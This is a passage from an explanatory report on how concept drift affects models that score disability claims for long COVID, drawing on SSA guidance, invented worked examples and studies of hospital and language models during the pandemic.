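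The illness also changed. The National Academies cite evidence that people who caught the Omicron variant were less likely to develop long COVID than people who caught earlier variants, and that vaccination lowers the risk. Both affect who becomes ill and therefore who applies, which changes P(X). If long COVID from later infections is also less disabling, that would be a separate change, in P(Y|X).

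### SSA's instructions to examiners

The Social Security Administration (SSA) responded to COVID-19 through emergency messages, which are instructions to its staff and the state agencies. In the first of the two relevant here, EM-20060, *Disability Cases with an Allegation of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* (December 2020), SSA told staff to add an electronic flag to a case when a person claimed COVID-19 as a medical condition or when staff found that the person had it as an impairment. The flag was only for identification, tracking and data collection, and staff otherwise processed flagged cases normally.

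The flag was an incomplete source of data. It did not distinguish long COVID from COVID-19 in general, and staff did not apply it to paper cases. They also had to remove it if the evidence did not establish COVID-19 as an impairment. A claimant who believed they had long COVID but could not prove an infection would therefore lose the flag, and might well be denied for the same reason. The allowance rate among flagged cases would probably be too high, because it would exclude some of these denials.

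Manual flagging has ended. SSA archived EM-20060 on 12 March 2024 with a comment that the commissioner had approved the decision to stop. Anyone looking for newer claims has to rely on diagnosis codes or the text of the files.

The second message, EM-21032, covers how to evaluate the cases. SSA issued it on 16 April 2021, according to *SSA Issues an Emergency Message for Evaluating COVID*, a summary by the US health agency SAMHSA, and revised it in August 2022 and March 2024. It lists three kinds of evidence from an acceptable medical source that can establish COVID-19, including its long-term effects, as an impairment: a positive viral test; a diagnostic test with findings consistent with COVID-19, such as lung abnormalities on a chest X-ray; or a diagnosis together with consistent signs, such as fever or cough. A positive antibody test is not enough by itself, because it may reflect a vaccination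 or a different coronavirus.

All three ways concern the original infection, so they are hard to use for someone who had a mild infection without a test or a doctor's visit and fell seriously ill afterwards. Hossein Estiri, who co-wrote the 58-hospital study, argues that long COVID does have objective markers and that patterns in medical records over time reveal them. He may be right, but an algorithm's classification is not among the kinds of proof that SSA lists, although a laboratory result that the algorithm flags might be.

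The message allows examiners to postpone a decision if they can't yet tell whether the illness will last 12 months. It also states that neither COVID-19 nor long COVID can meet a listing on its own, but either can equal one, alone or combined with other impairments. A new impairment that COVID-19 caused, such as a chronic lung disease, can meet the listing for that disease. If the pandemic made a required lung test unavailable, the claim could not meet the listing, but an examiner could still allow it on another basis.

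Most of this applies existing policy to a new disease, and the message repeatedly refers examiners to that policy. The message can still cause drift in the recorded decisions. Before April 2021, two examiners might reasonably have disagreed about whether a diagnosis without a positive test was sufficient, but afterwards they had the same instruction. If practice changed, identical files from March and May 2021 would have different labels. No published figures show whether practice changed.

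The March 2024 revision, EM-21032 REV 2, probably had no such effect. According to SSA's summary, it updated web links, removed references to EM-20060 and replaced a rescinded ruling with a newer one. A monitoring team that treated every new version as a rule change would have looked for drift here with little reason to expect it.

The 2024 version of EM-21032 appears to be still in force, although its printed retention date, 28 October 2025, has passed. The Social Security Administration still includes it in a reference list whose newest entries appear to date from November 2026. That list also includes some archived messages, but the agency's separate list of archived instructions, whose latest archive date is 12 November 2026, contains EM-20060 and the 2022 version of EM-21032 but not the 2024 version.

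### Code 1360

For a model, one of the most consequential instructions in EM-21032 is that examiners must record COVID-19 under an existing SSA impairment code, 1360, "Other Infectious and Parasitic Disorders". SSA's impairment codes are separate from the ICD-10-CM codes that doctors use. The Social Security Administration (2023) also lists code 1360 under respiratory disorders, with the codes for asthma, emphysema and tuberculosis. A claim based on long COVID can thus have the same code as a claim based on an unrelated infection.

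In an invented example, an agency receives 250 claims a quarter under code 1360, all from older causes, and should allow 50 of them. Long COVID then adds 1,000 claims under the same code, and the agency should allow 400 of them. The claims from older causes stay the same.

| What the model is given | Should be allowed, before | Should be allowed, after |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1360 only | 50 of 250 (20%) | 450 of 1,250 (36%) |
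| Code 1360 and an older cause | 50 of 250 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| Code 1360 and long COVID | No claims | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

The 36% is an average of the two groups, weighted by their shares of the claims:

P(allow | 1360) = (250/1,250) × 0.20 + (1,000/1,250) × 0.40 = 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36

If the model is given only the code, the input is the same as before but the probability of the correct output has risen from 20% to 36%, which is concept drift. If it is also given the cause, the probability for the older causes is still 20%, and long COVID claims are a new input with no earlier probability for comparison.

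In this example, "deny" is right more often than "allow" both before and after the drift, so a model that sees only the code and has to choose one answer should still choose "deny". But that answer is now wrong for 36% of the claims instead of 20%. Raising the model's probability of "allow" from 0.20 to 0.36 would make it correct for the code as a whole, but too high for the older causes and slightly too low for long COVID.

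In real files, the same illness can end up under several codes. The Social Security Administration's rules for entering diagnoses, *Completing Item 16A and 16B* (2025), state that a diagnosis should identify both the underlying cause and the disabling manifestation, or only the manifestation if the cause is unknown. So an examiner who accepts that a claimant had COVID-19 should use code 1360, but one who finds no proof of the infection may enter only a code for, say, a breathing disorder.

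Drift can be almost invisible when long COVID claims are spread across many symptom codes. In a second invented case, the 1,000 long COVID claims are divided evenly among ten common codes. Each code already has 2,000 claims, of which 400 should be allowed. Adding 100 claims, 40 of which should be allowed, raises the share that should be allowed from 20% to about 21% (440 of 2,100). The total number of new claims that should be allowed is the same as in the first case, but an analyst comparing rates code by code would probably mistake the change for noise.

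### Whether this is concept drift

Someone could object that none of this is concept drift, because the legal definition of disability did not change. On this view, the agency received different claims and should have decided them by the same standard, so only P(X) changed.

The objection is correct about the law. If X contained every fact the legal standard depends on, and Y were the legally correct decision, a fixed standard would give the same Y for the same X, whatever the illness. But a model has only the recorded facts. In the example of code 1360, the cause of the illness is an unrecorded factor of the kind Barboza and colleagues described. Because concept drift is defined here in terms of the recorded input, a model that receives only the code does face concept drift.

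How the change is described affects what an agency does with its old claims, even if everyone agrees on what happened. If the law had changed, the agency would have to correct the labels on those claims or discard them, because the old answers would be wrong under the new rule. With code 1360, the old answers are still right for the old causes, but the agency lacks labelled examples of the new cause and a field that separates it from the old ones.

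Recording the cause keeps older claims from being averaged with the new ones, but the model has no past decisions from which to learn how to use that input. If "long COVID" covers several illnesses, as the federal definition suggests, the field would also not stay reliable for long, because new variants and treatments could change the mix of illnesses. The National Academies also found that SSA's guide for health professionals gave too little guidance on assessing function or weighing severity, so even claims with the right cause recorded might receive inconsistent labels.

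The objection also assumes that the labels are the legally correct decisions, but a model learns from the decisions examiners actually made. Those decisions can change with guidance, medical knowledge and the available evidence while the statute stays the same. A model given every fact in the file could still face concept drift, because examiners could later decide the same facts differently.

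## Why a model trained on earlier claims misjudges new ones

How badly a model misjudges a new kind of claim depends on how it turns a file into a score. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, makes this easy to follow. The model has a weight for each term that can appear in a file. It adds the weights of the terms present to a baseline and converts the sum, z, into a probability of allowance:

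p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A positive weight raises the probability and a negative weight lowers it.

### Scoring one claim

Suppose the invented agency with 100,000 claims a quarter trained such a model on claims it decided before 2020. It then receives a file containing the terms "fatigue", "normal chest X-ray" and "long COVID". The weights are also invented.

| Part of the score | Weight | Running total | Probability of allowance |
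|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| "fatigue" | −0.4 | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| "normal chest X-ray" | −0.6 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| "long COVID" | 0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |

Since e² is about 7.39, the final probability is 1/8.39, or 0.12. In this simplified example, all 1,000 long COVID claims that quarter contain the same three terms and get the same score, although the agency should allow 400 of them. To match that rate, the score would have to be 0.40, which requires a sum of about −0.4, so "long COVID" would need a weight of about +1.6.

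The invented model is separate from QDD. According to the Social Security Administration's operating manual (2024), software scores a claim for QDD when the field office transfers the electronic file to the state agency. The invented model uses medical evidence that usually arrives later, and it estimates whether any claim should be allowed, not only which claims will succeed quickly.

### Why the score is too low

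The zero for "long COVID" comes from the way software converts text into numbers. In the common "bag of words" method, the software lists every term in the training files, gives each one a column, and counts how often it occurs in each file. The documentation of a widely used Python library, scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, warns that later text may contain words that were not in the training files and that the software will ignore them completely. Reserving a column for "long COVID" in 2019 would not have helped. Training changes the weight of term j in proportion to

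Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the model's probability for claim i, yᵢ is 1 for an allowance and 0 for a denial, and xᵢⱼ is the count of the term in that claim. If the count is zero in every old claim, the whole sum is zero and the weight stays where it started.

A model that counts single words would ignore "COVID" but still count "long", using whatever weight it had learned for that word from phrases like "long history of back pain". Some systems instead use feature hashing, which assigns words to columns by a formula rather than a list. Every new word therefore gets a column, but unrelated words can share one, according to scikit-learn's documentation. If the name of a new disease shared a column with an old word, it would take on that word's weight, possibly with the sign reversed.

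In this example, the familiar terms lower the score more than the missing one does. If "fatigue" and "normal chest X-ray" were uninformative about long COVID claims, removing their weights would raise the score from 0.12 to 0.27, recovering 1.0 of the 1.6 points missing from the sum. Both weights may have been correct for the claims the model was trained on. When someone claimed a lung disease, a normal X-ray was a good sign that the disease was mild, but it is much less informative about whether a person with post-exertional malaise can work five days in a row.

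Developers can look for this kind of dependence before deploying a model. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) propose simulating how cases arise, weakening one relation step by step, and testing the classifier on the simulated cases after each step. They change a relation's strength from β to (1 + δ)β, so δ = −0.35 makes it 35% weaker, and record the smallest change that pushes performance below a chosen threshold. In 2019 this could have revealed how heavily the agency's model relied on chest X-rays, but it could not have tested a relation that nobody had recorded. The basic form of the method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences several of the recorded ones, and a new illness entered under old symptom names violates that assumption.

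Missing tests also lower the score. Suppose the model has a weight of +1.5 for "abnormal exercise test", and a long COVID claimant whose file contains that result has a sum of −0.5 and a score of 0.38. If no doctor had ordered the test, the term would be absent and the score would be 0.12. The same claimant with a normal result would also score 0.12, unless the model had a separate term for normal results. Some penalty is fair, since the law requires objective evidence and a claim can fail without it. But an examiner who notices the gap can ask for the test, whereas the score doesn't show that anything is missing. Adding a term for "test not done" would help only if the reasons for skipping tests stayed the same, and in older files a missing test might mostly have meant that the doctor saw no need for one.

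The formula doesn't record how many similar claims the model learned from, so a score of 0.12 looks the same whether it rests on 5,000 old files or none. Because the weights add up, each additional familiar term with a negative weight lowers the score further. Adding "headache" (−0.3), "insomnia" (−0.3) and "normal blood tests" (−0.5) to the claim lowers the sum to −3.1 and the score to 0.04. A claimant with more symptoms and a more thorough doctor can therefore get a lower score. Statisticians can attach margins of error to the weights, but these only account for chance in which old claims were sampled, not for the possibility that the old weights no longer apply.

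Common conditions dominate the fit even when a model is retrained on newer claims, because training minimises the total error over all claims. An illness therefore has influence roughly in proportion to its numbers. If the agency trains on 20 quarters of claims and only the last one includes long COVID, long COVID accounts for only 1,000 of the 2 million claims. Cancer, which was very common among the quick allowances in the Abt Associates audit, would have a similar advantage in QDD's data. Developers also tend to drop terms that appear in very few files and to shrink the weights of rare ones towards zero. This is sensible protection against misspellings and coincidences, but here it weakens the one term that separates the new claims from the old. The shrinking could matter a lot when the model has only the first 20 long COVID claims to learn from, but would matter little once it has 1,000.

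The new labels may be wrong too. Suppose examiners knew so little about long COVID in the first quarter that they allowed only 100 of the 1,000 claims instead of the 400 that were valid. Retraining on those decisions would give "long COVID" a weight of about −0.2, which lowers the score from 0.12 to 0.10. The retrained model would be perfectly calibrated to the recorded decisions on these claims and would match 90% of them at a cut-off of 0.5. But it would miss all 400 valid claims, just like the old model, so its accuracy against the correct decisions would be only 60%. Appeals correct some of these labels, but only later and only for people who appeal.

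### How the total hides the error

Before long COVID, the hypothetical agency's model classified 90,000 of 100,000 claims correctly. With a cut-off of 0.5, it denies every long COVID claim, and 600 of those denials are correct.

| Group | Claims | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long COVID | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| All other claims | 99,000 | 89,100 | 90% |
| Total | 100,000 | 89,700 | 89.7% |

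If a subgroup makes up a share s of the caseload, and accuracy is a elsewhere and b in the subgroup, the total falls by

s × (a − b) = 0.01 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points. Even if the model were wrong on every long COVID claim, overall accuracy would still be 89.1%. At 60% accuracy, long COVID would have to reach about 3,300 claims a quarter before the total fell by one full point.

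A drop of 0.3 points is also hard to distinguish from sampling noise. If the agency checks a random sample of 2,000 decisions, the standard error of its accuracy estimate is about 0.7 points. The sample would contain around 20 long COVID claims, about eight of them wrongly decided. If the agency had correct answers for all 100,000 claims, it could distinguish the drop from sampling noise, but it couldn't identify the cause from the accuracy figure alone, because a slightly harder mix of back injury claims could produce the same drop. An improvement from 90% to 90.3% on the other claims would cancel the drop.

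Even the 60% accuracy overstates how well the model performs, because a rule that denied every long COVID claim without opening the file would do equally well. All 400 errors are people who should receive benefits. Since every claim in the group has the same score, every pair is tied and AUROC within the group is 0.5, no better than chance. The problem is clearer in a calibration check, where the scores imply 120 allowances when there should be 400. But the agency can calculate these figures only if it can identify the long COVID claims.

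### When a large language model reads the file

A large language model (LLM) learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It breaks an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces instead of discarding it, so "long COVID" could affect its output even if the phrase were new. If the training text runs well past 2020, it includes the phrase, and the model can relate it to relapses and post-exertional malaise. Such a model could plausibly avoid much of the error behind the 0.12. It could still apply medicine or rules that have since changed, or leave important evidence out of a summary.

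A model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, is a poor guide to how current its knowledge is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used text from different periods. Models can also give a cutoff that is too early while making up events from after their training, so asking a model isn't enough to establish how recent its information is.

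In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how LLMs' medical knowledge declines for more recent guidelines. They collected guidelines that had changed between versions and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions. Each offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Accuracy declined roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. A likely reason is that newer guidance had appeared in fewer documents. If so, an LLM could have gaps in its knowledge of a new disease even where the guidance came out well before its cutoff.

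Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) offer a similar explanation in *Facts Fade Fast*. They took 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict over time. Eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" without consulting any documents. They gave the outdated verdict 32.0% to 40.6% of the time. This headline figure is weaker than it looks, because random guessing among three answers would produce the outdated one about a third of the time. It is more telling that six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts than against the latest ones, although some of the differences were tiny. For one model with public training data, the researchers also checked the text and found that older reviews appeared in it more often.

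The obvious remedy is to give the model the current guidance. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), using 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5 then graded whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything the change required.

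| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest tested | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Incomplete answers aren't always harmful, since the missing part may be minor. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from Qwen3-4B and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong. The sample deliberately overrepresented some kinds of change, so these rates don't apply to the full set. Telling the small model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not measurably increase how often it fully incorporated that evidence.

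Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.6% of answers when a guideline had widened the group of patients it covered, compared with 3.0% when the recommendation was entirely new. A change in who qualifies for benefits resembles the widened guideline, so an LLM might handle the initial instructions on a new illness better than later amendments to them.

In practice, the system must also find the right document. Guan and colleagues tested this in a separate comparison by adding search tools to two models. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one tool and fell to 76.6% with another. In one failure, the tool retrieved the correct guideline along with other pages that may have conflicted with it. Accuracy on questions about older guidelines was only 25% to 54% of accuracy on questions about current ones. This is a problem for anyone reviewing old decisions, since checking whether a 2021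 denial followed SSA's instructions requires the 2021 version.

An LLM can give a persuasive explanation for a conclusion based on outdated knowledge. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan as an example of this "overconfident rationale". A European urology guideline suggested considering the drug for one type of cancer in 2024, then dropped it in 2025 after its US approval for that cancer was withdrawn. An LLM working from the older guideline could still argue fluently for the drug. In a disability case, an examiner might find a well-written argument for denial harder to question than a bare score of 0.12.

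Omissions from summaries are a separate problem, which up-to-date medical knowledge does not fix. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) cite an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five invented statements. In their own experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 hospital admissions, and their software ranked sentences from the notes that each summary seemed to have left out. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten sentences for each admission, and an average of 5.6 were meaningful omissions according to at least one of them. Counting sentences that only one clinician confirmed may overstate the number, but the clinicians reviewed only ten candidates from this method per admission, so other omissions may have gone unnoticed.

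Leaving a test result out of the summary has the same effect on a later scoring step as never ordering the test. In the earlier example, omitting the abnormal exercise test lowers the score from 0.38 to 0.12. Software that checks summaries can also miss such omissions. Lin and colleagues used clinicians' past summaries to train theirs to recognise important sentences. A checker trained this way on pre-2020 summaries could rank a sentence about crashes after exertion too low to flag, because few clinicians would have included one.

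None of these experiments used disability claims. The tests of medical knowledge drew on published guidelines and Cochrane reviews, which many websites and papers repeat. SSA's internal instructions probably appear in far fewer documents, so an LLM's unaided knowledge of them may well be worse.

### Models built on functional limits

One objection is that the designers chose the wrong inputs. Disability law largely concerns what people can still do, so a model could use functional limits, such as how long a person can sit or keep up a steady pace, instead of the diagnosis. Suppose that 40% of older claims recording a need to lie down during most working days should have been allowed, whatever the cause. A long COVID claim with the same entry would score 0.40, even though the model's training data included no long COVID claims.

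Let F stand for the recorded limits together with age, education and work experience, and D for the illness. The argument works if

P(Y | F, D) = P(Y | F)

meaning that once F is known, the illness makes no further difference to the correct decision. This comes closest to being true at the last two of SSA's five steps, where examiners compare a person's remaining capacity with the demands of jobs. It fails for claims that an earlier step settles. Two people may be equally limited, but if only one has a laboratory finding that establishes an impairment, the other's claim ends at step 2. The forecast that an illness will last 12 months also depends on which illness it is, as does a match with a listing at step 3.

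The recorded limits must also mean the same thing for each illness. The files of two claimants, one with a back injury and one with long COVID, might both state "can sit for six hours". Because of post-exertional malaise, the second person may not manage it two days in a row. If 10% of the back injury claims with this entry should be allowed but 40% of the long COVID claims should, the model faces concept drift again, this time in a functional entry instead of a symptom. Recording how capacity varies over several days would help if the older claims contained enough such records to learn from.

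Where those conditions hold, a functional model should transfer better, but there is no known published test of one on SSA claims. Such a model would also have limited use in early screening like QDD, because QDD's software scores a claim before the state agency has assessed what the person can do.

A functional model would also be more exposed if SSA switches to new job data, because the same limits could then rule out different jobs, which could change P(Y | F) for both old and new illnesses.

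## What happened to medical models during the pandemic

No known study has tested a disability model on claims from both before and after 2020. Researchers have run such tests on hospital models, which predict events like death after surgery or admission from an emergency department. The results show how far performance can drop when cases change suddenly and which measures detect the drop, but not how large the effect would be for benefit claims. A hospital usually learns within days or weeks whether a patient died, whereas a disability agency may wait months for an examiner's decision, which may be wrong. Hospital caseloads also changed within weeks and then partly changed back, while long COVID claims could only build up slowly. Most of these studies ran the models on stored records, so no doctor acted on the scores.

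### Testing in order of time

Developers often test a model on cases held back at random from training. Suppose the invented agency has 20 quarters of claims, and only the last quarter includes long COVID claims, 1,000 of them. If the developers hold back one claim in five, about 800 long COVID claims go into the training set and 200 into the test set. The model can learn from the 800 and may do well on the 200. But the agency had no long COVID claims to train on when that quarter began, and its deployed model scored all 1,000 at 0.12.

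A random split overstates later accuracy. The training and test sets share the same P(x) and P(y|x), each averaged over all the periods, so the test can't detect changes between periods. A time-ordered test trains the model only on cases from before a chosen date and evaluates it only on later ones.

In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* (2022), Roland, Böck and colleagues measured the difference at a hospital in Linz, Austria. Their models used routine blood tests to predict whether a patient would test positive for COVID-19. The table shows two of the six kinds of model they tried: logistic regression, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

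| Test | AUROC, XGBoost | AUROC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all patients, with 2019 patients as extra negatives | 0.963 | 0.960 |
| Random split, tested only on 2020 patients | 0.917 | 0.888 |
| Trained on data up to October 2020, tested on November and December | 0.814 | 0.773 |

All six kinds of model got worse at each step. The first fall probably has little to do with time. Patients from 2019 came to the hospital for many reasons, so they were easy to tell apart from COVID-19 patients. The 2020 patients had all taken a COVID-19 test, many because a doctor suspected the disease, and their blood results tended to look alike whether or not they had it. A random split conceals the second fall, from 0.917 to 0.814 for XGBoost. The share of positive samples also rose between those two tests, from 8% to 32%, but label shift alone cannot change AUROC.

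Even the second fall may not be entirely due to drift, because the time-ordered split gave the models about 230 positive cases to learn from, compared with roughly 620 in the random split. The hospital had only 291 positive cases before November 2020 and 785 in the last two months of the year. A hospital that deployed such a model in November would have had the same shortage, so 0.814 is still the better forecast of its performance.

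The result of a time-ordered test also goes out of date. Roland and colleagues simulated a series of deployments, training a model on data up to a certain month and then testing it on each of the next two months. AUROC was usually lower in the second month. Random splits are still used, however. In 2025, *Multi-scale Data Improves Performance of Machine Learning Model for Long COVID Prediction* reported results from ten random splits. Repeating the split shows how much a score depends on chance, but every repetition still mixes data from different periods.

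### Surgery and emergency admission

A time-ordered test can't measure the effect of an event that hasn't happened yet. Kagerbauer and colleagues trained 269 models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital after surgery, using 102,666 cases from one German university hospital from June 2014 to December 2019. The mean AUROC was 0.92 on patients from January to March 2020 and 0.87 on patients from April and May 2020, during the first wave.

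A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), fell much further, from a mean of 0.22 to 0.07. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it catches. AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.01 here, roughly the share of patients who died. When deaths are this rare, a model can rank most patients correctly, and so keep a high AUROC, even though most of the patients it ranks as highest risk survive.

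The death rate stayed at about 1%, so label shift is an unlikely cause. The inputs changed a good deal. For instance, patients were older, and staff ordered blood tests for 38% of them, up from 31% in the first three months of the year.

Chance may also have affected the results, because only 22 of the 2,251 patients in the first-wave test died, and AUPR depends heavily on where a model ranks those few people. The study's very small p-values don't rule this out, since they compare many models that were all tested on the same 22 deaths.

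Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust in advance by giving older data less weight, training only on the last six months of 2019, or rescaling the numerical inputs. None of these methods prevented the fall. This is not surprising, because they used only data from before the pandemic, and none of those data described a hospital that had postponed most of its planned operations.

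The same group had followed similar models for longer in an earlier study, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023). They trained an XGBoost model on cases from June 2014 to March 2020 and left it unchanged until October 2021.

| Test period | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back cases, June 2014 to March 2020 | 0.951 | 0.144 |
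| First wave, April to May 2020 | 0.914 | 0.074 |
| June to September 2020 | 0.931 | 0.150 |
| Second wave, October 2020 to May 2021 | 0.944 | 0.177 |
| June to October 2021 | 0.944 | 0.118 |

The model recovered without retraining as the hospital returned to roughly its old mix of patients. A neural network trained on the same data was less steady, with an AUROC of 0.958 in the second wave and 0.899 after it. A disability agency could not count on a similar recovery, because long COVID was a lasting change in who applied.

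When Andonov and colleagues added first-wave cases to the training data, the retrained models did worse in the following months than the original ones. XGBoost scored 0.907 after retraining, compared with 0.931 before, and the neural network scored 0.747, compared with 0.907. They conclude that hospitals should not retrain too early on a change that may be temporary. The advice is sensible, but these results are weak evidence for it. The margins of error for the two XGBoost models overlap, and first-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data. The new XGBoost model also scored lower on held-out cases from its own training period, at 0.923 against 0.951, so the retraining itself may have gone less well.

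In an English emergency department, the fall was smaller but easier to distinguish from chance. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict at triage, the first assessment on arrival, whether a patient would be admitted to hospital. They used 82,402 attendances at Southampton General Hospital from April 2019 to April 2020, with the earliest 40,309 for training. AUROC was 0.856 on the next 37,367 and 0.826 on the 4,726 that followed the national lockdown in March 2020. It did not fall measurably in the first weeks of March, although the mix of patients had already begun to change.

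Average precision, which summarises the same curve as AUPR, rose during the lockdown even as AUROC fell, because people with minor injuries stayed away and a larger share of those who came needed admission. An invented example shows how precision can rise while a model gets worse. Before the lockdown, 300 of 1,000 patients need admission, and the model flags 225 of them along with 140 of the other 700, so 62% of the patients it flags need admission. During it, 500 of 1,000 need admission, and the model flags 375 of them along with 125 of the other 500. Now 75% of the patients it flags need admission, but it wrongly flags 25% of those who could go home, up from 20%. In Duckworth and colleagues' data, the model also wrongly flagged a larger share of the patients who went home, at a fixed recall of 75%.

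### Sepsis alerts

When the pandemic began, hospitals were already using a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US company that makes medical records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model alerts staff when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. Epic released the model in 2018, so its training data could not have included COVID-19 patients. The University of Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many alerts.

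*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted sepsis alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

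Part of the percentage increase came from having fewer patients in the hospitals. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the rate would have been 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts, and the study didn't measure how many of them were correct. COVID-19 patients were often severely ill, so the model may have been identifying real deterioration. Even correct alerts can cause problems if there are more than nurses can handle or if they prompt treatment for bacterial sepsis in patients with a viral disease.

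Later studies suggest that the model was weak even without a pandemic surge, and that drift therefore did not cause all of its problems in April 2020. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the original version detected 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct.

Epic released a redesigned version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters between 2023 and 2025. Across four health systems, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the new version, the health systems still needed very different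 thresholds, from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, to catch 60% of cases, and only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

The reported AUROC also depends on what counts as one prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the usual test keeps only each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 by this method in 31,951 hospital stays, but 0.62 when every score is counted separately. The second figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to judge each alert when it arrives.

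### Models that stayed stable

Some models performed about as well during the pandemic as before it. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built separate models for sepsis, delirium (sudden confusion) and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. One was a community hospital, with training data from 2009 to 2017, and the other specialised in heart disease and diabetes, with training data from 2017 and 2018. They tested the six models on later patients up to 2021 and found no significant difference in AUROC between years for any of them, and no surge in alerts. For kidney injury at the community hospital, AUROC was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021.

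Calibration did shift for sepsis and delirium, though not for kidney injury. To see whether this mattered in practice, the team calculated each model's net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alerts, N is the number of predictions, and t is the risk at which a doctor would act. At t = 0.1, nine false alerts cancel out one correct alert. Net benefit did not change significantly over the years at the thresholds of interest. Some of the researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company, and they were evaluating their own models, so an independent replication would be useful.

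An Australian study by Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, followed one model for longer. They trained it on 133,814 emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict hospital admission, then tested it quarter by quarter on another 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The model's AUROC was 0.860 on data from the training years and averaged 0.875 afterwards, so it would have seemed stable to anyone who checked only that measure.

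The hospital would have used the model to plan beds, however, by adding up the patients' probabilities to estimate how many would be admitted that day. If every probability is slightly too high, AUROC can stay the same while the errors add up in the total. The average error in the daily bed count rose from almost zero in the training years to 7.4 beds. A modest change in the admission rate can cause errors on this scale. In 2022, about 206 patients came each day and the hospital admitted 28.1% of them, compared with 30.7% in the training years, a difference of about five beds. Regular retraining reduced the average error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds, but the error still grew over time.

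Researchers sometimes reported that a model was "stable" only because they chose a measure that could not detect the change. This can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC did fall in the surgical and Southampton studies.

The length of the test period probably matters too. The surgical study tested its models on the two worst months, whereas Cabanillas Silva and colleagues compared whole years. In Andonov and colleagues' data, the first wave made up only 8% of all cases from April 2020 to October 2021, so an average over the whole period would have almost hidden the dip. A disability agency that reports accuracy once a year could similarly miss a quarter in which accuracy fell.

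The models also used different inputs. The best surgical models relied on entries such as the number of consultations before the operation and the units of blood ordered. These depend on staff decisions as well as the patient's health, and staff routines changed when hospitals reorganised for the pandemic. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues had removed some such inputs before training, including tests that doctors order only for patients they already consider high-risk. But their models still used clinical notes, which staff decisions also influence.

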